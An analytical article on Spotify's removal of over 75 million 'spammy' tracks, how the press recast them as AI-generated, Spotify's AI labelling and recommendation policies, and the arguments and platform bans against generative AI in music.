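# Spotify's removal of 75 million tracks and the debate over AI in music

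## What Spotify removed, and where the figure of 75 million comes from

Arab News' *Saudi artists weigh AI's role in music* (2026), a report from Riyadh dated 27 August, begins by noting that artificial intelligence (AI) is already used in recording studios. The newspaper asked Saudi musicians how much AI they would accept, and they disagreed. A guitarist was content to leave chores such as writing out tablature to AI, a DJ would also use it for mixing and mastering, and the frontman of a death metal band wanted no generative AI in any art form.

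To show why the matter was pressing, the newspaper wrote that Spotify, the largest subscription service for streaming music, had removed more than 75 million AI-generated "spam" tracks over the previous year. It added that Spotify is not banning AI-generated music. But if Spotify permits such music, it removed the tracks for some other reason, and AI may not have made all of them. Spotify did not say that AI had made them all when it first published the number eleven months earlier.

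### How a recording reaches a streaming service

Musicians do not normally put recordings on Spotify themselves. They send the audio file and its metadata (the title, artist's name and credits) to a distributor such as DistroKid, CD Baby or Amuse, which delivers recordings to streaming services and passes back the royalties. Artists with a record contract usually leave this to the label. Spotify then lists the track on the artist's profile. Sam Duboff, Spotify's global head of marketing and policy for the music business, told journalists in September 2025 that licensed third parties upload all the music on the service, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*.

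Spotify therefore receives a finished file that need not contain any sign of how it was made. Until late 2025, streaming services did not give artists a place in the credits to say whether they had used AI.

A music generator, such as Suno or Udio, produces a finished recording from a text prompt or an audio sample. Its developers train it on a large body of recordings and lyrics, called the training data. A user can describe a style and a subject in one sentence and get back a complete song with singing and accompaniment. The process takes seconds and requires no musical skill, and TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026) attributes part of the growth in uploads to it.

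A fully AI-generated track is a recording whose vocals and instruments all come from a music generator. An AI-assisted track is one that people made using AI for part of the work, such as mixing, drafting the lyrics or supplying one instrument. A spam track is one that someone uploads to game a streaming service, for example by mass upload, duplication or misleading metadata, whether or not AI made it.

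So spam and AI music only partly overlap. Someone who records forty seconds of rain and uploads it a thousand times under different titles has produced a thousand spam tracks without any AI. AI music can also comply with Spotify's rules. The Velvet Sundown, which describes itself as a "synthetic music project", drew a large audience on Spotify in the summer of 2025. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the band's profile was still active and that a new album had gone up in July. The band was breaking no rule because it was not pretending to be an existing artist.

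Spotify also removes music for reasons other than spam. In 2023, according to Michigan Public, it took down a song with AI-cloned vocals of Drake and The Weeknd after the record company Universal Music Group invoked copyright. The objection was that the song used the two singers' voices without their permission.

### The statement of September 2025

The figure of 75 million comes from a statement that Spotify issued on 25 September 2025. Most of the statement concerned new policies: a rule against unauthorised voice clones (synthetic singing made to sound like a particular person), a spam filter, and support for a standard by which artists can disclose their use of AI. Spotify mentioned the figure briefly, in a paragraph on what it had already done. It said that it had invested heavily in fighting spam over the previous decade, and that in the previous twelve months alone, "a period marked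 by the explosion of generative AI tools", it had removed "over 75 million spammy tracks".

That sentence only places the removals and the spread of AI in the same twelve months. It would be true whether AI made nearly all of the tracks, half of them, or far fewer. Spotify's statement did not give the share made by AI.

Nor did Spotify divide the total by type of spam. It did list the tactics that it counts as spam, and these are the best available guide to what it removed:

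- **Mass uploads.** One uploader delivers tracks in very large numbers. The Namibian's *Spotify removes 75m AI songs* describes the typical stock as ambient sounds, meditation music and repetitive instrumentals under invented artist names, which the uploader then has bots play.
- **Duplicates.** The uploader delivers the same recording repeatedly with altered metadata, so that it looks like many different tracks.
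- **SEO hacks.** SEO is search engine optimisation. Here it means wording titles and names so that the track turns up when people search for something else.
- **Artificially short tracks.** A play earns a royalty once it passes 30 seconds. A track that runs just over 30 seconds collects the payment in the least possible time.

None of these tactics requires AI. TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026) reports Duboff's view that AI has given spammers no entirely new tactics but has greatly increased what they can do with the old ones. Mass uploading requires a lot of audio, and a music generator supplies it for almost nothing. It is reasonable to suppose that AI made a substantial part of the 75 million tracks, but the tactics on Spotify's list do not help determine how large a part.

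Spotify had already removed the 75 million tracks when its new spam filter began to roll out in September 2025, so the removals relied on older systems. Several reports conflate the removals with the filter, which Spotify said would tag offending tracks and uploaders and stop recommending them.

### How "spammy" became "AI-generated"

Within a day, press reports were conflating spam tracks with AI-generated ones. Lee (2025), in *Spotify removes 75m spammy sludge AI tracks*, published on 26 September, has "AI tracks" in the headline but just "spam tracks" in the text. The Quietus' *Spotify Removes 75 Million ‘Spam’ Tracks Amid AI Crackdown* has "spam" in the headline but 75 million "AI-generated tracks" in the opening sentence. MusicRadar's *This change is about strengthening trust across the platform* calls them "AI-created", and Hinton (2025), in *Spotify announces AI crackdown, removes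 75 million tracks from platform*, wrote that they were "made with generative AI tools".

Nerdist's *Here’s Why Spotify Just Removed 75 Million Songs* wrongly said that Spotify removed the songs because they "aren't the work of actual humans". Spotify said in the same statement that it treats all music equally, regardless of the tools used to make it, and The Velvet Sundown was still on the service.

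Spotify is partly responsible for the confusion. It announced a spam count in a statement about AI protections, and it called the tactics on its list "slop". The word is a loose term for low-value material produced in bulk, and most people now associate it with AI. A journalist in a hurry could easily conclude that the 75 million tracks were AI-generated.

Duboff repeated the figure when he visited Australia in July 2026. Bandwagon's *Spotify removes over 75 million AI-generated spam tracks* quotes him describing low-effort, mass-produced and mass-uploaded content as "AI slop" and then, after an ellipsis, saying that "we've removed over 75 million spammy tracks in the last year". This seems to be the closest anyone at Spotify has come to calling the removed tracks AI-made, but he still calls them "spammy", and the ellipsis makes it hard to tell how closely he meant to connect the two remarks.

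Later accounts of the Australian visit changed the period as well as the description. On 17 July, TechSpot reported that Spotify had removed 75 million AI-generated tracks "in 2025 alone". Three days later, TechCentral.ie wrote that Spotify had "now removed" them and gave no period. The Namibian, carrying a South African report, called it one of the biggest clean-ups in the industry's history, which makes a year or more of routine enforcement sound like a single event. Hypebot published *Good News! Spotify Removed 75 Million AI-Generated Slop Music Tracks* (2026) on 6 August. The wording "AI-generated 'spam' tracks" was standard by the time Arab News published its report three weeks later, but the newspaper was more careful than most in adding that Spotify permits AI music.

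### One count or several

Spotify repeated the figure on 20 October 2026, in an update on the year since its first statement. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026) puts it at more than 75 million "spammy tracks". Paul (2026), in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*, quotes Spotify as saying it removed the tracks for "serious or repeated violations of our rules". The phrase quoted in Paul's text is "slop or spam", and "AI-generated" appears only in the headline. Spotify separately counted another 50 million tracks that it had kept out of recommendations, many of which remain on the service.

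It is unclear whether these were another 75 million tracks or the same ones. EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) notes that Spotify did not specify the period for the October total. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, dates the removals to "the last year" in one place and to "earlier this year" in another.

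The two figures could be separate counts. Duboff's "in the last year", taken literally in July 2026, means July 2025 to July 2026, and an update on the past year's work would naturally report that year's removals. If so, Spotify removed more than 75 million tracks before September 2025 and roughly as many again afterwards. The totals still could not simply be added, because Duboff's twelve months would overlap with the original twelve by about ten weeks.

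Spotify gave the same figure, "over 75 million", in September 2025, July 2026 and October 2026, which suggests that all three statements refer to a single count. Meanwhile, the supply of AI-generated music grew quickly. Deezer, a smaller French streaming service that publishes such figures, was receiving about 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in September 2025 and about 75,000 a day by April 2026. It seems more likely that a company spokesman reused a familiar statistic than that removals reached the same round number in two different years. But a coincidence is possible, because "over 75 million" could describe a wide range of totals.

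No source settles the question, but the single count seems somewhat more likely. Either way, it would be a mistake to add the figures together or to treat the repetition as evidence that the amount of spam is steady.

### Seventy-five million out of what

Many reports compared the removals with Spotify's whole catalogue to convey their scale. MusicRadar put the catalogue at around 100 million tracks. ZME Science gave two figures in one article, first "nearly half" of the total archive and later nearly three-quarters of an active catalogue of 100 million. Digital Watch's *Spotify removes 75 million tracks in AI crackdown* also gives "almost half". Neither outlet explains how it arrived at about half, but 75 million is 43 per cent of 175 million, so someone may have added the removed tracks to the 100 million that remained.

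The 75 million removed tracks were separate from the 100 million in Spotify's catalogue, so Spotify did not delete three songs out of every four. The 100 million figure was supposed to count only the tracks on offer. It also describes the catalogue at one moment, while the removals accumulated over twelve months.

The 100 million figure was almost certainly out of date as well. *The AI Music Streaming Flood* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Gustav Söderström, Spotify's co-chief executive, put the catalogue at around 250 million tracks in April 2026. Spotify would have had to add some 700,000 tracks a day to grow from 100 million to 250 million between September and April, but its own figure for new uploads is about 100,000 a day. This suggests the catalogue was already far above 100 million when the comparison appeared. The removals come to 30 per cent of 250 million, which is still a large share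 but much less startling than the original comparison.

Counting tracks is also a poor way to measure what people hear. The data company Luminate found 253 million tracks on the world's audio streaming services at the end of 2025, and Ingham calculated from its figures that 55.3 million of them were not played that year. A service could lose tens of millions of tracks without any listener noticing. Spotify said in September 2025 that tracks that appear to come mainly from a prompt received a "de minimis level" of listening, meaning too little to matter.

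Some of the 75 million tracks were never available to play, so "removed" is slightly misleading. According to The Quietus, Spotify's existing filters identified some of the tracks before upload, and the company took others down later, after finding them fraudulent. ZME Science gives the same account. Neither reports how many tracks were in each group, so the filters may have stopped most of them or only a few.

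Duboff said in Australia that Spotify receives 100,000 uploads a day. That is about 36.5 million tracks a year, roughly half the number Spotify says it removed in a year. The gap could arise because Spotify also deleted older tracks, because it doesn't count the tracks its filters block as uploads, or both. The figure of 100,000 may also be a rough and rather low estimate. Ingham calculated from Deezer's figures that Deezer receives about 170,000 tracks a day in total, and distributors commonly send the same recording to many services at once.

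The 100,000 figure, whatever its accuracy, covers all new music, including human performances. TechSpot reported it as 100,000 "songs" uploaded by bots each day, which Duboff does not appear to have said. TechCentral.ie combined it with an estimate that 44 per cent of new music is AI-generated, and calculated that Spotify gets tens of thousands of AI tracks a day. The 44 per cent matches the share Deezer reported in April 2026 for new music delivered to its own service. Spotify's share may be similar because of how distribution works, but that is an assumption.

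### What Spotify has not published

Deezer's numbers provide a rough test of the claim that AI made all 75 million tracks. Deezer detected 13.4 million AI-generated tracks in 2025, according to MusicRadar's *Daily deliveries keep increasing* (2026). The total for the twelve months covered by Spotify's first count should be lower. Deezer was receiving 30,000 a day only at the end of that period, and even that rate over the full twelve months would give about 11 million. Spotify's figure is nearly seven times as large. If Spotify removed the 75 million in the following year instead, Deezer's April 2026 rate of 75,000 a day would give about 27 million, which is still far short.

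This test could be wrong. Deezer's software may miss AI tracks, spammers may favour Spotify because it has more listeners and pays out more in total, and Spotify may be counting repeated attempts to upload the same file. Still, the gap is wide enough to make "75 million AI-generated tracks" improbable without evidence for it.

Spotify could settle the matter by publishing the AI share. It gave no figure in September 2025, and press accounts of its October 2026 update don't include one. Deezer regularly reports the AI share of the tracks it receives. TechRadar (2026) relays Deezer's latest claim that AI made more than half of the tracks it received in June 2026.

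Spotify may not have a reliable figure to give. In the October update it said that AI detection "has limitations" and that it combines detection tools with other signals, such as upload patterns and listener feedback. An uploader who delivers ten thousand near-identical tracks in a week is breaking the rules however the tracks were made, and Spotify can remove them without finding out whether AI was involved. The company also holds that AI use is a spectrum, so a count of AI tracks would depend on how much AI use qualifies a track.

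The number of uploaders is also missing, and the right remedy depends on it. The 75 million tracks could have come from a few hundred industrial operations, which would be a matter for fraud investigators and the distributors that accept their deliveries. They could also have come from several hundred thousand people trying their luck, which would suggest that the payment rules themselves invite abuse.

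Spotify also hasn't said how often it removes a track by mistake, how many uploaders appeal, or how many tracks it restores. It recognises the risk of mistakes, since it promised in September 2025 to introduce its new filter conservatively to avoid penalising the wrong uploaders. But the filter came after the first 75 million removals, so the promise didn't cover them. If Spotify had been wrong about one track in a hundred (an invented rate, for illustration), it would have removed 750,000 tracks that broke no rule.

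## Spotify's position: act against deception and leave the tools to artists

Spotify can remove a spam track without finding out whether AI made it. Its wider AI policy, set out in a September 2025 statement, is similarly to act against conduct that harms listeners or other musicians and leave the choice of tools to the artist. Spotify has since added several badges and controls, some of which are hard to reconcile with this position.

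### The argument for leaving AI to artists

Spotify's statement compares generative AI to earlier inventions such as multitrack tape, synthesisers and Auto-Tune. The comparison is not very persuasive by itself, because a synthesiser could not produce a finished song from a typed sentence. The company's better argument is that it would be hard to decide where a ban should start. It describes AI use as "a spectrum, not a binary", because artists may use AI for some parts of a production and not for others.

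A singer might write and perform a song and have AI master the recording. On her next song, she might also have AI generate a string part. On the third, she might write the lyrics but have a music generator sing them, and on the fourth she might just type a prompt. Most people would see a large difference between the first song and the fourth, but a ban needs an exact boundary, and two songs that differ by one string part could fall on opposite sides of it. Duboff said in July 2026, according to TechCentral.ie, that the line between what does and does not count as AI music makes the situation difficult.

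DistroKid asks musicians to disclose audio, lyrics or compositions that AI generated, but not pitch correction or AI-assisted mixing and mastering. This distinction works well enough for a line in the credits, where a mistake does the musician little harm. If Spotify used it to decide whether a song could stay on the platform, a mistake could cost the musician everything the song earns there.

Spotify can also argue that the harms people associate with AI music do not depend on AI. An uploader can attach either an AI-generated or a human recording to a famous artist's profile, and Spotify's policy covers both. A ban on AI music would not stop uploaders from doing this with human recordings, and it would punish songwriters who use music generators openly.

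Spotify relies heavily on artists to disclose how they made a recording, and many would stop disclosing their use of AI if doing so lost them listeners. The company therefore promised in September 2025 not to down-rank a track because its artist had disclosed how it was made.

Spotify could leave the doubtful cases alone and still act on recordings that are almost wholly AI-generated. According to Paul, the rival service Tidal plans to tag such recordings and let them stay, but not let them earn money. Spotify's restraint is therefore a choice, and the company also has a commercial reason for it, since it is building a paid AI tool that will let fans make licensed covers and remixes.

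### Removal from the service

Spotify's most severe penalty is removing a track, as it did with the 75 million spam tracks. It reserves this for repeated violations of its rules or violations it judges to be serious.

The right of appeal is uncertain. Spotify's *Reporting content* tells uploaders that they "may be able to submit an appeal", that the options vary by location, and that they should follow the instructions in any notice they receive.

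Appeals over streaming fraud (using bots or paid accounts to play tracks and collect royalties) can go through the distributor. AWAL's *Spotify Artificial Activity Appeals Process* describes one distributor's process, in which Spotify notifies the artist, AWAL passes on the details, and the artist fills in a form about all their recent promotion. The form suits artists who didn't know that a promoter they hired used bots.

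It is less helpful to someone whose music attracts bots for no obvious reason. Hot Press' *Spotify announces new policies embracing AI use in music* quotes Peter Sas, a Hungarian composer whose listening figures had "jumped from almost nothing to a lot". He blamed a promotion bot. Spotify had not yet taken his music down, but he expected it to and thought he could do nothing about it. A musician who had bought no promotion would have very little to write on AWAL's form.

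Spotify also removes unauthorised voice clones, though only after a complaint. Spotify's *Music that impersonates another artist's voice* bans any song that replicates a real artist's voice without permission, whether with AI or by another method. An uploader cannot avoid the ban by calling the song an "AI version" of the singer or by leaving the singer's name out of the credits. Certain forms of parody are exempt.

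Spotify does not know whether a singer has agreed to the use of their voice, so the artist or someone acting for them has to file the claim. The company reviews each claim and may remove the song. It describes no separate appeal for the uploader, who would have to rely on the general procedure.

Of all Spotify's measures, this one best fits the company's stated principle, because it depends on the artist's consent rather than the technology used. It also gives artists a ground for complaint other than copyright, which Universal invoked in 2023 against the imitation of Drake and The Weeknd. Its weakness is that somebody has to notice the clone. A little-known singer may never find out about one, whereas a star has a record company to look for imitations.

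### Still on Spotify but harder to find

The autumn 2025 spam filter has a milder effect. Spotify stops recommending tracks that use the tactics on its list, but the tracks stay on the service, as Relix's *Spotify Targets AI “Slop” and Embraces AI Music in New Policy* points out. Spotify did not announce an appeals process with the filter.

Spotify said the filter would help stop spammers from collecting royalties. It can do this when spammers rely on real listeners finding their tracks in recommended playlists. But spammers who use bots to play their tracks don't need recommendations, so Spotify has to catch that fraud by other means.

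Spotify also took more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks out of recommendations in 2026. Houghton says they no longer appear in personalised playlists such as Discover Weekly and Release Radar, or in playlists compiled by Spotify's editors.

Spotify said it had looked at the tracks listeners skipped, ignored or asked not to hear. According to Paul, it found that these were "consistently ones identified as slop or spam". River (2026), in *Spotify Removes Over 50 Million AI 'Slop and Spam' Tracks*, takes this to mean that Spotify finds AI songs by watching how listeners react. But people skip human music too, Spotify was talking about slop and spam rather than AI songs in general, and listeners' reactions are only one of the signals it combines.

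Spotify's finding that listeners skip slop is also less impressive than it sounds, because Spotify may use skips to help identify slop in the first place.

A more serious problem is that Spotify has published a list of spam tactics but no comparable definition of slop. An amateur who uploads one dull song has broken no rule, yet the song might end up among the 50 million if enough people skip it. The amateur could reasonably object to the word "slop", even though any recommendation system will drop an unpopular song. Press accounts of the October update mention neither a notice to the uploader nor an appeal.

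Holt (2026), in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*, criticises the company from the other side, because it has not necessarily deleted the tracks it cut from recommendations. Listeners can still play those that remain, and Spotify pays its standard royalties on legitimate streams. This is a fair complaint about spam, since it is odd to keep a track available after concluding that someone uploaded it to game the service. The complaint is weaker for slop, because Spotify's position does not require it to delete music for being bad. Leaving a track up also limits the damage when the company has misjudged it.

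The AI Persona badge likewise takes an artist out of recommendations. Spotify announced it on 11 August 2026 and planned to start showing it in mid-September. Spotify defines an AI Persona as an artist whose public identity represents "an AI-generated photorealistic human". Artists can declare this themselves. Spotify also reviews profiles, starting with those above an unspecified audience threshold, and applies the label "Likely AI Persona" to those it identifies. Stereogum reported that Spotify had applied badges to thousands of profiles by October.

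The badge appears next to the artist's name on the profile, in search results and in playlists. The music stays on Spotify, but Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* explains that the music will reach only people who follow the artist or search for it.

Spotify offers a clearer appeal here than for its other penalties. It notifies the artist, who can confirm or contest the badge. If the artist does nothing, the badge stays. Spotify makes the final decision, and it may review a profile again if the artist changes the name, picture or biography.

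Spotify hopes that people who run AI Personas will declare them voluntarily, but it gives them little reason to. It stops recommending a profile once it is declared. If the owner doesn't declare it, Spotify may keep recommending it until reviewers reach the profile, and then excludes it in the same way with a slightly different badge.

### Credits, verification and control of profiles

AI Credits carry no penalty. Since 16 April 2026, artists have been able to state through their distributor that AI generated a specific part of a track, such as the lyrics, vocals, instruments or production. Spotify shows this in the song's credits on its mobile app, but not on the artist's profile, and it does not label the track as a whole. A fully AI-generated track therefore has at most a list of separate AI contributions, from which listeners have to infer that AI made all of it.

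Disclosure is voluntary, and not all distributors offer the option yet. Spotify says artists submit tens of thousands of credits a day. One track may have several, so this figure doesn't show what share of the 100,000 daily uploads include them.

We Rave You's *Spotify is now showing AI credits in song info* (2026) objects that the system relies entirely on voluntary disclosure and detects nothing. One of its examples is a producer who runs a vocal through an AI pitch tool and does not declare it. Pitch correction needs no credit under DistroKid's guidance, but the objection holds for more important cases. If someone generates an entire song and declares nothing, the credits will show no more AI use than those of a song made without it.

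Spotify does not dispute this. *AI Credits*, its help page for listeners, warns that a track without an AI credit may still involve AI. Spotify has also called the feature an incomplete solution and said it is working on an industry-wide standard.

In April 2026, Spotify introduced Verified by Spotify, a badge for artists who appear to be real people. Spotify normally looks for at least 10,000 monthly listeners over three consecutive months and 1,000 followers. It also looks for evidence of a career outside the app, such as concert dates, merchandise or linked social media accounts. Spotify's reviewers decide who gets the badge, and the company can withdraw it from artists who break its rules. Spotify doesn't describe a way for artists without the badge to appeal, but says they may still receive it later.

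Spotify's badge verifies artists, not songs, and a verified artist may use AI. CBS News wrongly described it as showing whether a person or AI created a song. In August 2026 Spotify said the badge covered more than 99 per cent of the artists whom listeners actively search for, and by October it had verified 300,000 artists. That is good coverage for listeners who already know whom they want to hear. A new band with 300 listeners has the greatest need to prove that it is human, but it cannot normally qualify.

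Artist Profile Protection lets artists decide whether a release appears under their name. It covers releases credited to the wrong artist, either by mistake or because an uploader wants to exploit that artist's audience. Spotify notifies artists who have switched it on when a release arrives under their name, and they can remove themselves from it before it comes out or up to 28 days afterwards. If they do nothing, the release normally comes out on schedule with their name on it, but artists with access to advanced settings must approve a release for it to go live on time.

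Spotify began testing the tool with a limited group of artists in March 2026. McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, reports that Spotify plans to offer it to all artists by the end of the year.

### Whether Spotify treats all music equally

In September 2025 Spotify said that "all music is treated equally, regardless of the tools used to make it". Eleven months later it announced that it would exclude AI Personas from recommendations by default. Spotify explains the apparent contradiction by saying that the badge is "about the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made".

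Ruth, a hypothetical dental nurse, uses a music generator to produce every sound on her songs. She releases one a month under her own name and photograph. She is not spamming and her songs imitate nobody's voice, so Spotify has no grounds to remove them. Her identity is real, so the AI Persona badge does not apply. Her songs can earn royalties and appear in recommendations like anyone else's. She can credit AI for the lyrics, vocals, instruments and production, but she doesn't have to. If she doesn't, her profile will show her real name and photograph with no mention of AI.

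Ruth might still be refused verification, because Spotify will not verify profiles that "appear to primarily represent AI-generated or AI-persona artists". She is not an AI Persona, but the wording implies that "AI-generated" artists are a separate category, which could include a person whose music all comes from a generator. Spotify does verify artists who use AI responsibly "as part of their creative process", but it does not make clear whether AI can be the whole process, and Ruth's eligibility depends on that.

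Spotify may also recommend her songs less often. It uses AI detection tools among its signals for slop and spam, so a positive result could count against her songs even though she has deceived nobody. How much it would count is unknown, but if it counts at all, the tools she used affect how Spotify treats her music.

Four musicians might play every note themselves but, to stay anonymous, fill their profile with AI-generated photographs of people who do not exist. They would fit the definition of an AI Persona and drop out of recommendations, while Ruth's fully AI-generated songs would stay in. Spotify can defend this outcome, because the band misled listeners about who its members were and Ruth did not. But a listener who relied on the badge to avoid AI music would be wrong about both of them.

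Carman (2026), in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*, observes that much of the music on profiles with the badge is probably AI-generated too. But an uploader of AI songs can fairly easily stay outside the badge's definition by using a cartoon instead of a photorealistic face.

The distinction between identity and method explains the badge better than it explains why Spotify excludes AI Personas from recommendations. Once an AI Persona has a badge, listeners know that they are not hearing from a real person with that face. Spotify still leaves the music out of recommendations, even if the people behind it declared the persona themselves. It gives a separate reason for this, which is that its programming is "focused on elevating music from authentic artists building careers in music". Many musicians would welcome that, but it is a preference for human musicians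 rather than a rule against deception.

Critics doubt that Spotify has applied this preference to its own playlists. Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026) recalls the journalist Liz Pelly's reporting on "ghost artists", whose background music Spotify commissioned for its playlists and licensed at a lower royalty rate. It also cites the musician Damon Krukowski on Johan Röhr, whose music has appeared under more than 650 pseudonyms and regularly appears in Spotify's official playlists.

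Human musicians made this music, so the new badge does not cover it. Stage names are an old and respectable custom. But Spotify justified the badge by saying that listeners must be able to trust that an artist "is who they say they are", and someone who hears the same composer under dozens of names is also mistaken about who the artist is.

Spotify's two statements are compatible if "treated equally" refers to access and pay but not to promotion. The context supports this reading, since the phrase ends a sentence about paying royalties according to listening. On this reading, equal treatment helps an unknown artist less than it first appears to, because recommendations are one of the main ways to find an audience, and they helped The Velvet Sundown find one in 2025.

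Spotify has shifted its emphasis toward human artists. In October 2026, in a passage Houghton quotes, the company predicted that "listeners will value human artistry even more" as AI makes music more abundant, and said its job was to make Spotify the place where listeners find that artistry. McNeal reports that it had updated its recommendation system several times in six months to recommend more music by human artists. Spotify still accepts and pays for AI music, but it no longer claims to be indifferent about what it promotes.

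### Lorde and "About the Song"

Spotify has promised to leave the use of AI in making music to artists. The promise does not cover Spotify's own use of AI to describe their music. The New Zealand singer Lorde objected to that practice in July 2026.

The dispute was over "About the Song", a feature that Spotify launched in February 2026. It shows short summaries drawn from third-party sources while a song plays, and mxdwn reports that AI writes them. On Instagram, Lorde posted the summary of "Current Affairs", a track from her album *Virgin*. According to the summary, she performed the song on tour in her underwear while a dancer poured water over her. Far Out's *Lorde slams new AI-generated Spotify feature* notes that the scene belonged to a different song, "GRWM".

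Besides complaining about the mistake, Lorde wrote that reducing a song to "an AI-generated meaning right at the source" limited free interpretation, and she asked Spotify to let artists opt out. MusicRadar's *Hey Spotify, I’m going to go out on a limb* quotes the company's reply that the feature is in beta, "presents cited information from third-party sources", and will improve with feedback from artists and fans. The summary cited an Australian review of her Brisbane concert, but it is unclear whether the reviewer or the AI confused the two songs.

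Spotify's reply partly answers the charge of inaccuracy, since a reader can check a cited source. It does not answer Lorde's objection about interpretation, because even an accurate summary shows listeners someone else's account of a song as it plays. Spotify requires an artist's permission before anyone clones their voice, and it plans to include only participating artists in its remix tool. For "About the Song," it removed the text Lorde complained about but kept the material from other sources, and its reply did not mention an opt-out.

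## The case for keeping generative AI out of music

Lurelin, the frontman of the Saudi death metal band Ataraxiom, told Arab News that he was "completely anti-generative AI in all art forms, not just music". The other two musicians in the article would let AI do some of the work. Lurelin gave two reasons for refusing it altogether, and they rule out different uses of it.

One artist argues that a song draws its worth from a life someone has lived. "How can you sing the blues if you can't cry?" he asked. He also argues that music draws its worth from people working together. Some of his greatest works, he said, came from working with others, and "that is what keeps the work alive". He thinks Saudi Arabia's growing music infrastructure lets new artists develop this way, through collaboration and performance.

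A song can draw on lived experience without involving collaboration, as when a singer working alone records a song about her divorce. Four friends who meet to argue over which of a music generator's outputs to release are collaborating, but they may have put nothing of their lives into the song.

The argument from collaboration concerns what musicians lose when they stop needing one another, and it doesn't depend on what a machine can feel. A producer who can generate a bass part has no reason to call a bassist, and so never hears the bassist's better idea. But this argument has little force for a musician who would have worked alone anyway, and even less for a novelist. Since Lurelin rejects generative AI in every art form, including the solitary ones, his position has to rest mainly on lived experience.

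### Other musicians who refuse

Some musicians refuse AI because they value the work of making music. Jack Antonoff, who has produced records for Taylor Swift and Lana Del Rey, called making music "a holy process" in an Instagram post in May 2026. MusicRadar's *To everyone who is gassed up* quotes him as saying that he and his peers had never wanted the work to become "quicker or easier". Tom Shear, who records electronic music as Assemblage 23, says in Side-Line's *After Bandcamp's 'No AI' ban* (2026) that "the work is the fun part and the whole point".

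This is a good answer to anyone who advertises a music generator by its speed. It is also personal, as Shear recognizes. He says he would never argue for depriving listeners of an AI-generated song they love, though he wants it labeled.

The American singer SZA is angrier, and her complaint is partly about race. Skiddle's *SZA criticises AI for "disproportionately" affecting Black music* (2026) reports that she told i-D magazine in March 2026 that she felt "at war because of AI". She objected to AI covers of Olivia Dean, who had only just broken through and "can't even collect the streams". She was also offended by the kind of Black music AI was producing, which she called "weird, stereotypical struggle music".

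In June, SZA returned to the subject on Instagram, calling musicians who support AI music "disgusting", according to TheWrap. She also alleged that the producer Diplo owned part of Suno and was trying to train it on Black writers and producers. According to Variety's *SZA Slams 'Disgusting' Artists Using AI*, it is unclear whether Diplo has invested in the company, and his representatives did not immediately respond to the allegation.

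SZA wrote in the same posts that she had yet to hear "a white AI song". Some well-known AI acts fit her description. DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) reports that Xania Monet, for instance, has had gospel and R&B hits, but also that Breaking Rust, an AI country act, reached number one on a Billboard country chart in November 2025. SZA offered no count to show that AI affects Black music disproportionately.

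Licences and payments could in principle address her complaints about unlicensed training and lost income, but they would do less about the "struggle music". A music generator can produce a song about hardship in the style of a Black singer even when nobody involved has endured it, and it may well rely on stereotypes. Lurelin's question about the blues matters especially here because Black Americans created the genre.

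### Bandcamp's ban

On 13 January 2026, Bandcamp, an online store where musicians sell recordings to fans, banned music and audio "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI". It also banned using AI tools to impersonate other artists "or styles". CDM, a music technology site, described Bandcamp as the first major platform to strictly prohibit generative AI.

Even Bandcamp's policy is milder than Lurelin's position, because a song can stay if AI generated only a minor part of it. The limit is unclear because Bandcamp did not define "substantial part", and CDM pointed out that the company had not defined "generative AI" either.

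To enforce its rules, Bandcamp asks users to flag music that appears to rely heavily on generative AI. Its staff then review the reports, and the company reserves the right to remove music "on suspicion of being AI-generated", without having to prove that it is.

An act called Valkyrae should have been easy to identify, because its Bandcamp profile said that its songs were "written by Sal and composed by Suno AI". The albums were still on sale a couple of months after Bandcamp's ban, as Sal Thomas, the man behind them, remarked in an online forum. *You may be listening to AI music without knowing it* (2026) recounts how Indicator's reporters flagged the profile five times through Bandcamp's own tool. Bandcamp took it down only after they asked the company for comment.

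In January 2026 a member of a goth forum reported Moonvampire, a darkwave act from Kazakhstan, to Bandcamp, citing its rapid releases and other users' suspicions. Bandcamp replied that it had found a violation and removed the content. The artist denied ever using AI in music and said that the best-known tracks combined beats bought from an online marketplace with the artist's own vocals. Other forum members were not convinced. The forum's list of suspected AI acts recorded AI in Moonvampire's artwork but its use in the music as "debatable". Bandcamp's rule covers only music and audio, so AI artwork alone would not break it.

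Side-Line, which reported the dispute, also collected about ten complaints about deleted accounts, missing albums and pages hidden from search. Most are claims by the people affected, and some don't establish that AI was the reason or even that Bandcamp removed the music. They are too few and uncertain to give an error rate. Still, Bandcamp left up an act that openly credited Suno while it removed one that denied using AI, as one might expect when enforcement depends on who gets reported and how persistently.

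The ban has also kept some music from reaching the site. A darkwave label owner told Side-Line that he had shelved several albums made largely with AI. He thought the music was good enough to press "tomorrow", but he expected listeners to argue about whether the artists had cheated, and he feared for the reputation of everyone on the label.

Bandcamp could adopt a ban more easily than a large streaming service. It makes its money from people who buy particular records, so an uploader gains little by flooding it with tracks nobody wants. Other companies have followed with narrower rules. The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music. Here's how other streaming platforms compare* (2026) reports that Qobuz, a high-fidelity streaming service, prohibits music made entirely by AI.

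Tidal went further in November 2026 with a plan to delete fully AI-generated tracks. Since July it had kept such tracks but paid no royalties on them. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely* that the deletions will start on 9 December and are expected to cover 29 million tracks. Unlike Spotify's 75 million, this figure counts music that Tidal attributes to AI, whether or not it is spam. Tidal loses few listeners by deleting it. Boles (2026) reports in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* that 96 per cent of the tracks Tidal had tagged as AI-generated went unplayed in the previous three months.

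Ash Avildsen, the founder of Sumerian Records, plans to launch Bands.com in March 2027 as a music and video platform that is "anti-AI" from the start (Seneca, 2026, *Ash Avildsen Announces Bands.com Anti-AI Music & Video Platform*).

### Whether it matters how a song came about

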